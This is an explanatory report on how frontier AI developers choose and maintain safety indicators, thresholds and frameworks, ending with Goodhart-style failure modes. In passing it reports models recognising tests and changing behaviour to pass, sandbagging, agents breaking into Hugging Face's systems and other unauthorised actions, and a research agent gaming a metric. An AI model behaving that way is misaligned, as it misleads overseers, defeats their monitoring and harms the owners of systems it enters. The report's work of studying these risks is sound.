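# Selecting and maintaining a standing set of safety indicators for frontier AI developers

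## What a standing set of safety indicators is

A standing set of safety indicators is a fixed list of measurements that an organisation takes at regular intervals to detect changes in risk. Central banks use such sets to monitor the financial system, and regulators of nuclear and chemical plants use them to spot warning signs of accidents. The practice is new among frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AI progress, identifies a lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains, and does not settle which minimal set of indicators developers should report.

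Every quarter, a developer's board and, where one exists, its regulator want numbers that show whether risk has risen since the last quarter. But between meetings the developer may have released a new model, dropped a test that every model now passes and faced an attack nobody had planned for, all of which make the comparison harder. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, includes a pledge to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. Carrying out such a pledge requires a list of things to count.

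### Terms

An *indicator* is a measurement taken repeatedly as a stand-in for something that cannot be measured directly. For example, a developer can count how many of 200 practice break-ins a model completes, as a stand-in for how much the model would help a criminal break into a bank's network. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for comparing countries, notes that an indicator evaluated at regular intervals can show the direction of change. A *standing set* is a list of indicators that keeps the same definitions, schedule and owner from one reading to the next, such as the handful of figures that a developer's safety committee receives in the first week of each quarter. A *threshold* is a value that triggers an action fixed in advance. For example, the developer might limit who may use the model once it completes half the practice break-ins.

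Many AI indicators are *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks on which AI models receive scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent a wider phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the rule is that the model's answer must exactly match the reference answer.

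*Validity* is the degree to which an indicator reflects what it stands for, and an indicator can lack it without anyone noticing. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, yet *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score track their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A board that saw the score rise might therefore mistake better reasoning for less bias. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of validity.

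A benchmark reaches *saturation* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models, as when the five best models all score between 96% and 98% on a coding test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the best models have similar scores well below the maximum and a later advance may separate them again. Saturation can be good news if the test is valid, since models have then learnt the task. But when a test of a dangerous ability is saturated, the developer knows the model can do everything tested and can no longer measure how much more it can do.

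*Leading indicators* change before harm occurs, and *lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened. The share of an AI agent's risky actions that a person reviewed on time is a leading indicator, and the number of computer systems the agent entered without permission is a lagging one. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wants chemical plants to track both for every important safety control. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) includes near misses in the lagging count, because chance often determines whether a failure ends in a minor event or a catastrophe.

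Finally, a *composite index* is one number computed from several indicators. In IEEE Spectrum in April 2024, MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, described a single safety grade for a chatbot, like a car's crash rating, that breaks down into separate grades for each type of hazard. The OECD lists ease of reading among the advantages of a composite index, but warns that it can hide serious failings in one dimension. For example, if a developer's filter got better at stopping fraud but worse at stopping bomb-making, the index could stay the same or even improve.

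### Four things to measure

A set of safety indicators for AI can measure what models can do, how they behave, how well safeguards work, and what has gone wrong in use. Capability is what a model can achieve when someone tries to get its best performance. Behaviour is what it tends to do, such as whether an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) takes steps that nobody assigned. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from the model, such as a filter on dangerous requests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes all of these in its list of what developers could report to governments, along with incidents and near misses, which it notes were missing from incident databases at the time.

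Keeping these measurements separate matters because they can move in opposite directions. A hacking score may double in a year when risk falls, if safeguards improved faster. A model with modest abilities may ignore instructions that a more capable one follows. The measurements also fail in different ways. NPR reported that evaluators worry models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass, which would make behaviour tests in particular less reliable. Incident counts depend on people's willingness to report.

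Human oversight is also a safeguard, though it is easy to overlook. As AI systems take over research and engineering inside a developer (AI R&D automation), staff may check less of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies watch for this by tracking the permissions they grant to AI systems, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and how researchers divide their time.

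### Release tests, and indicators that trigger action

The better-known form of AI safety testing is the one-off test before a release. It covers one question about one model, and its conditions often make comparison hard. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model but that it received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, according to NPR. Readers cannot identify a trend by comparing the result of a shortened test with that of a full one.

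A release test can become an indicator if the developer repeats it on the same terms. It will still miss changes in risk between releases, as customers find new uses and attackers find ways round a filter. HSE makes the equivalent point about audits, which can be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration, and places indicators between the occasional audit and the routine inspection.

Some indicators only inform judgement. For example, a committee that sees staff handing more work to agents each quarter may ask why and decide to do nothing. Other indicators trigger an action that the committee has decided on beforehand. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs two kinds of indicator in such a rule. When a key risk indicator (KRI), which measures danger, reaches its threshold, a key control indicator (KCI), which measures the safeguards, must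 reach a matching threshold.

A trigger protects against a board talking itself out of acting. But it also makes a bad definition more harmful, because people have a reason to influence any number that has consequences, a tendency that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists as Goodhart's law. An indicator that only informs can have a rougher definition.

### Continuity against relevance

Every standing set involves a conflict, because a series needs a fixed definition to be useful but a changing one to stay relevant.

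Suppose a developer's models score 12%, 35%, 71% and 96% on a hacking test in four successive half-years. The test has tracked the rise, but it is now nearly useless because the next model can gain at most four points, however dangerous it is. The developer writes a harder test, on which the latest model scores 30%. The fall from 96% to 30% reflects the harder test, not a change in risk. To join the two series, the developer has to run both tests on the same models for a while. Bean and colleagues similarly advise anyone who adapts an older benchmark to report how results on the new version compare with those on the original. The overlap has to start before every recent model scores near 100% on the old test, because after that the old scores can't show how a difference on one scale translates to the other.

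HSE tells chemical plants to review the scope of their indicators every few years, which looks too slow for AI. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and in 42.9% of those less than two years old. Most of these benchmarks are general tests of language models, and the saturation measure also picks up some stagnation, so the rate for safety tests could differ. Still, a capability test kept unchanged for five years will probably saturate within that time.

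Each time a developer revises a test, the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, and a developer with bad results has a motive to call the test outdated. Some indicators also need revision more often than others. A count of serious incidents can keep the same definition through many generations of models, while a capability test becomes less informative as models improve.

### The five decisions

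Whoever builds a set has to decide which indicators to include, how to define each one, who measures them, what values trigger action, and when to revise or retire them.

HSE favours a small number of carefully chosen indicators. In its worked example of a chemical storage site, it narrows the candidates to one lagging and at most two leading indicators for each safety control. The OECD recommends selecting indicators for their soundness, relevance, coverage, measurability and relation to each other. Measurability is a reasonable criterion but a risky one, and the OECD itself warns that ignoring what is hard to measure can lead to bad policy. People who build AI benchmarks also face the temptation to use what is convenient: 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took their tasks solely from readily available datasets.

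The definition must specify what is being measured, not just name it. Of the papers in that review, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. For a standing set, the definition must also fix the measurement procedure. Akhtar and colleagues found that leaderboards for the same benchmark often differ in set-up and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare. A developer that changes its set-up between quarters creates the same problem for its own results over time.

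Choosing who measures an indicator involves a tradeoff between access to data and independence from the developer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that many of the most informative signs of AI R&D automation, such as the share of code that agents write, are proprietary, so developers are best placed to track them. Outsiders can estimate some things from public sources, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests starting with researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power. They need the developer's permission to use data that isn't public. According to NPR, the evaluation nonprofit METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

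HSE insists that the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, should set the value that triggers action. Otherwise, the person who would have to explain a breach decides what counts as one. HSE also expects some of these values to be wrong at first and wants managers to revisit them.

The decision about revising or retiring an indicator is the easiest to put off. Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing the procedure for this while designing the benchmark, and applying it once leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. It is also harder to make exceptions to a rule that was written before the bad results came in.

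### An invented example

The developer below and all its figures are invented. Its board's risk committee sets the thresholds, and the owners answer for the measurements.

| Indicator | Measures | Owner | Frequency | Threshold and action | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 200 fixed hacking exercises that the newest model completes | Capability | Head of capability testing | Monthly | 50% or more: no wider release unless the filter stops at least 99% of harmful requests | Saturation |
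| Unauthorised actions by agents per 1,000 simulated office tasks | Behaviour | Head of alignment research | Monthly | More than 10: agents need human approval for every action | Models recognise the simulation |
| Share of harmful requests that the filter stops, on new prompts from outside testers | Safeguards | Security director | Quarterly | Below 99%: no new release until engineers fix the filter | Testers recycle attacks that the filter already knows |
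| Share of agents' high-risk actions that a person reviews within 24 hours | Safeguards (human oversight) | Operations director | Weekly | Below 95%: agents lose permission for those actions | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Serious incidents and near misses | What has gone wrong in use | Chief risk officer | Quarterly | Any: investigation. Three or more: special board meeting | Staff stop reporting, or narrow the definition |

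In one quarter, the hacking score rises from 44% to 48%, unauthorised actions stay at 6, and incidents rise from one to four. The filter stops 99.3% of harmful requests, and people review 97% of high-risk actions on time. Four of the five indicators are within their thresholds, and a composite index might well have shown a good quarter.

According to HSE, when the leading indicators are on target but the lagging one is poor, the control itself is probably ineffective. In this case, people review the actions on time but incidents still happen. Late reviews with no incidents would suggest that the leading indicator is too far removed from the control that matters.

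The committee should also ask how much of the movement is noise. If the 200 exercises are a random sample of possible ones, a score near 48% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a four-point rise may be due to chance, and the score could cross the 50% trigger by chance too. (Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.) The incident count is even less reliable. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, and the incidents were independent, at least four of the five would fall in the later quarter about 19% of the time. The increase is ample reason to investigate each incident, but it is only weak evidence that the rate has gone up.

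## What developers' safety frameworks and their overseers have chosen to track

Frontier AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies that state which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and six that had promised one but not published it. Most of the twelve track two to four kinds of risk, usually from the same short list: hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems.

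### Three frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), and the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, AI R&D automation | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI R&D automation; misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as an illustration only |
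| Levels | High and Critical | A ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASL) | One critical level for most risks |
| Security against theft of the model | No stated level that counts as sufficient | None defined for ASL-4 | A level on a scale from RAND, a research institute, for each threshold |
| If safeguards fall short | Halt development at Critical | Pause training of more capable models | No clear commitment to halt |

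Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February 2026. The new version drops the company's pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A standing set of indicators also needs a testing schedule, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular one. OpenAI tests when it plans to deploy a model that might reach a new threshold, so the timing of its tests depends on its releases. Of the twelve, only Anthropic scheduled its tests both by the calendar and by the growth in computing power used for training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised a test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

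Thresholds can also disappear between versions. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because its model had passed them. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. They argue that observers can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or retreating from its commitments unless it publishes a log of its changes with reasons.

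OpenAI publicly revised its safety framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows it to release more dangerous models if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

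Few developers explain why they track some risks and not others. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all five of these:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
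- *Severe*: the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or at that cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could stop it from following.

"Measurable" here means that a test of the model can track the harm. A risk that shows up only in use, for example through customer complaints or the number of accounts OpenAI bans, fails the criterion even if it is easy to count.

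OpenAI puts some risks that fail its criteria for tracking on a second list, called "Research Categories". It develops tests for these risks but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them. They include *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real conditions, and the ability to undermine safeguards. Any organisation with a standing set of indicators could keep a similar list of risks that it considers important but can't yet measure, since these otherwise tend to be forgotten at the next review.

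OpenAI writes the thresholds for its tracked categories as descriptions. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. One threshold for AI self-improvement is more exact. A model reaches Critical if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. The fixed reference years are useful for tracking an indicator over time, since a comparison with "current tools" would become more lenient each year as the tools improved.

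OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores should count as a warning. A committee of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results with other evidence and may ask for a deeper study, so a score alone does not settle whether a model has reached a threshold. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model.

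#### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI kept cybersecurity and the biological and chemical part of the weapons category. It split up model autonomy and kept tracking only its self-improvement part. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to the research list, and the difficulty of measuring them was clearly a factor. OpenAI explained the move by saying that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

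Persuasion is no longer on either list. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not meet its criteria, which it had built around a specific definition of severe harm. It also cited its rules against political manipulation and its monitoring for misuse. OpenAI did not give difficulty of measurement as the reason, so the removal is only weak evidence of measurability drift, the gradual replacement of important indicators with ones that are easy to collect.

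A year later OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law. The framework also lists hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing capability for each of those risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. That could be right, but monitoring can also produce an indicator. OpenAI could report how many influence operations it shuts down each quarter, although the number would partly depend on how hard it looked for them.

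The two documents also define serious harm differently. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An incident that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the governance framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

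#### The revision announced in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but changed neither the five criteria nor the list of tracked categories. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

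OpenAI did change its safeguards. For models above a certain level of capability, it began to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The 30-minute target could easily become a standing indicator, such as the share of alerts that arrive on time each month. The five criteria would not have led OpenAI to this indicator, because they select dangerous capabilities, and the Hugging Face incident was also a failure of behaviour and containment.

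Astra was also the first test of the Critical threshold, at which the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, while Astra's rating was still uncertain, OpenAI held back many workloads and let others continue under its strictest security. The threshold affected what the company did, but the incident happened at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

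It is less clear who maintains the set. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### From a tolerable risk to a pair of thresholds

A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" does not itself include a reason for setting it at that level. Campos and colleagues propose a three-step method for deriving thresholds from a limit on risk.

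The developer first sets a *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. The tolerance can limit the probability of a given amount of damage or of a specific scenario. For example, a developer might accept at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, but want developers to state their own until regulators do. In aviation, the regulator already sets it: the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

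The next step is a *risk model*, which breaks the path from a capability to a harm into steps and assigns each a probability. Experts have to supply much of this model. For example, a developer could ask them which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks can then serve as the key risk indicator (KRI). Unlike most benchmarks, these tasks come with an estimate of how success on them would affect real-world risk.

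The last step is to set thresholds for the KRI and its paired key control indicator (KCI). Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the KRI threshold, the risk model determines how good the safeguard has to be. If the developer can't make the safeguard that good, it must stop development until it can.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The following figures are invented to show how a risk model could link that score to that security level.

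Let *t* be the chance that criminals steal the model within a year, and *d* the chance that they then cause $500 million in damage with it. The developer needs

*t* × *d* < 1%.

Experts estimate that *d* is 4% for a model that scores below 60% and 20% for one that scores 60%. They put *t* at 15% under security level 2 and 4% under level 3.

| Cybench score | Security level | Yearly risk (*t* × *d*) | Within tolerance? |
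|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 2 | 15% × 4% = 0.6% | Yes |
| 60% | 2 | 15% × 20% = 3% | No |
| 60% | 3 | 4% × 20% = 0.8% | Yes |

So level 2 is enough until the score reaches 60%, when the developer needs level 3. A higher score would require another pair, because *d* would rise again.

The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If *d* is really 40%, level 3 leaves a risk of 1.6%, yet both indicators would still show no problem. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between capability and risk remain difficult to establish. Theft is also only one route to the harm. If customers could cause the same damage through the ordinary service, the two routes would have to share the 1%, and a theft risk of 0.8% might leave too little for the other. The developer would then need a second safeguard indicator, such as the number of *jailbreaks* per month (cases in which a user's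 prompts get around the model's restrictions).

Even with rough numbers, the scheme helps a developer decide which indicators to include and when to revise them. An indicator deserves a place if it measures a step in the risk model, and the developer should revise it when that model changes, for instance because testers have found a new route to harm. Some of those steps lie outside the company, and Campos and colleagues recommend tracking external signals as well, such as the growing use of language models in cybercrime.

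### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, turned this scheme into 65 criteria and scored the twelve frameworks against them. They divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups and weighted the criteria within each group by their own judgement of importance. Scores range from 0% for something a framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and a firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

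Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best framework | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
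| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The indicators and their thresholds belong to the second group, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds on the risk side. Results were worse on the safeguard side, where no company scored above 10% for a numerical threshold on protection against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Only two scored above zero for a numerical threshold on security. One of them, Google DeepMind, earned 50% for tying RAND's security levels to its capability thresholds. It also had the highest score, again 50%, for arguing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk tolerable, while six companies scored 10% or less for this.

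No framework pairs a dangerous capability with a measurable standard for the filters and monitors meant to stop its misuse, and at most two pair one with a measurable standard for security. The frameworks therefore contain very little that a board could copy to track safeguards every quarter.

SaferAI devised the scheme as well as the rating, and the two papers share three authors, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI would. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, publish their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, and describe the standard as aspirational. The finding about safeguard thresholds is more reliable than the ranking because anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

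Organizations that rate developers also have to maintain their indicators. In 2024 SaferAI scored everything a company had published. In the next edition it scored only safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more. This made the comparison between companies fairer, but a change in a company's score between the two editions may reflect the new scope. SaferAI now says it keeps its method fixed so it can track companies over time.

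The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, looks at companies' safety practices well beyond their frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six domains. Because of this wider scope, the index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on some points and Google DeepMind's has more discretionary wording. A company could improve its position in the index by publishing more research, and in SaferAI's rating by rewriting a few sentences of its framework.

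### What overseers require

The law can require a company to publish a framework or to report the same measurements at regular intervals, and so far overseers have mostly chosen frameworks. A regulator can use a framework to check whether the company kept its promises. If the company reported the same measurements regularly, the regulator could see, for example, that a filter stopped 99% of harmful requests in spring and 96% in summer, and ask why.

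In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. To meet the code, OpenAI commits to assessing its governance framework at least once every 12 months. Every six months it also decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

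California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This requirement comes closer to producing a series of indicators, but the developer decides what the assessments measure, so successive summaries may not contain comparable figures. New York's RAISE Act follows the same general pattern of published frameworks and incident reports.

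OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Like release tests, these assessments will show a trend only if evaluators repeat them on the same terms.

None of these rules prescribes a common list of measurements with fixed definitions. Tests become outdated quickly, and a number written into law is hard to change. These reasons for not prescribing a list apply less to incident counts, whose definitions age more slowly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Without an agreed definition and an earlier count, nobody can say whether the alleged figure represents a rise.

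### What companies write and what they do

Published documents are weak evidence of which indicators a company uses. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may do less than it promises or more than it discloses. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Anthropic described in 2022 how it had testers search its models for unexpected problems. If a later framework leaves out this practice, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic stopped or didn't mention it.

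Companies also rely on measurements that their frameworks leave out. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But none of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to perplexity.

Including an indicator in a framework also doesn't show that it works. A company can earn a good score for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model doesn't reach it. Someone would need the test results and the records of what staff did with them to find that out. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give such access to four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, evaluation data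 and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

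## Theory of why indicators lose their meaning

A well-chosen indicator can still stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Since the 1970s, economists and social scientists have between them described four ways this happens. *Selection on noise* happens when someone picks the highest score and so also selects for luck. *Gaming* means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Loss of variation* occurs when scores bunch together and no longer separate good from bad. *Measurability drift* is a gradual shift towards indicators that are easy to collect. A developer needs to know which of these it is facing, because a remedy for gaming can be useless against drift or even speed it up.

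### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had set targets for the money supply, and he had noticed that the old statistical relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. His law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a paraphrase that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997.

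Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic models in 1976. A relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under the old policy, so it can fail when a new policy gives them reason to behave differently. Suppose a developer finds that accounts with more than ten refused requests a day usually belong to attackers. Once it starts blocking those accounts, attackers spread their requests over many accounts, and the count no longer identifies them.

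The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His example of both effects is the share of crimes that police solve. Some officers corrupted the number by putting off recording complaints until they had solved them. Use of the indicator also distorted the justice system, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

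Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. His most useful case compares Chicago's vote count with its census. The vote count was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs and power depended on votes, while politicians had hardly used the census. The comparison covers only one city, but it suggests that how far a number can be trusted may depend more on the consequences attached to it than on the precautions protecting it.

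Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal:

- *Regressional*: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- *Extremal*: scores move into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for the gauge.
- *Causal*: whoever relies on the measure changes the relationship by acting on it, as when a wind farm slows the wind that its planners measured.
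- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the measure.

The regressional and extremal variants fit, at least loosely, under selection on noise, and the causal and adversarial variants fit under gaming. All four take the metric as given. Loss of variation needs a separate explanation because an accurate measure can still fail to distinguish between the things it measures. Measurability drift also needs its own explanation, because people change which measures they use.

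### Selection on noise

Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. That version is probably safer than average, but it probably also had better luck on the test. The following illustration uses invented figures.

Let true safety *G* have mean 0 and variance 1 across all versions. The indicator *M* adds independent noise *N*, also with mean 0 and variance 1, and both are normally distributed. Then *M* = *G* + *N*, and the expected true safety of a version that scores *m* is

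E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)) = *m* / 2.

A version that scores 3 therefore has an expected true safety of only 1.5 and a less than 2% chance of being as safe as its score suggests. This effect occurs without anyone cheating, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid it.

Selection on noise causes scores to fall on retesting. Versions that scored 3 will average 1.5 on a second, independent test of the same accuracy. Rerunning the same questions may hide the fall, because those questions may happen to suit the selected versions.

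Selecting models by score also weakens the correlation between score and true safety, a less obvious effect that is easy to misread. In the illustration, the correlation is 0.71 across all versions but only 0.37 among those that score above 2, roughly the top 8%. A committee that sees only the models that passed could conclude that the test has deteriorated when it is as good as before.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest variant to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores. But the correction depends on how the noise is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail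 of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. For example, if a rare software fault gives a model an enormous score, the very highest scores will mostly come from the fault, and a version that scores 30 may well be less safe than one that scores 3.

The illustration also assumes that errors are unrelated to true safety. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to avoid this assumption, and in practice the two may well be related. An honesty test might measure honesty in weak models but, in models capable enough to recognise the test, mostly measure that recognition. This would be an extremal failure, in which scores suddenly stop matching behaviour in use. According to *Embedded Agency*, such breaks often come with little or no warning, so a long record of good agreement among weaker models offers limited reassurance.

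### Gaming

In colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A case from Texarkana, in the United States, is closer to AI testing. Private contractors there taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. Campbell reports that the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, then argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

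Gaming an indicator doesn't require an intention to deceive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that was supposed to improve a system for sorting items into groups and subgroups. The agent found that it could raise the coherence score by making the groups ever smaller, until many of the lowest-level groups contained a single item and the result was unusable. A developer can mislead itself in a similar way by training a model on tasks that resemble the safety test, which may improve the model's skill at the test more than its safety.

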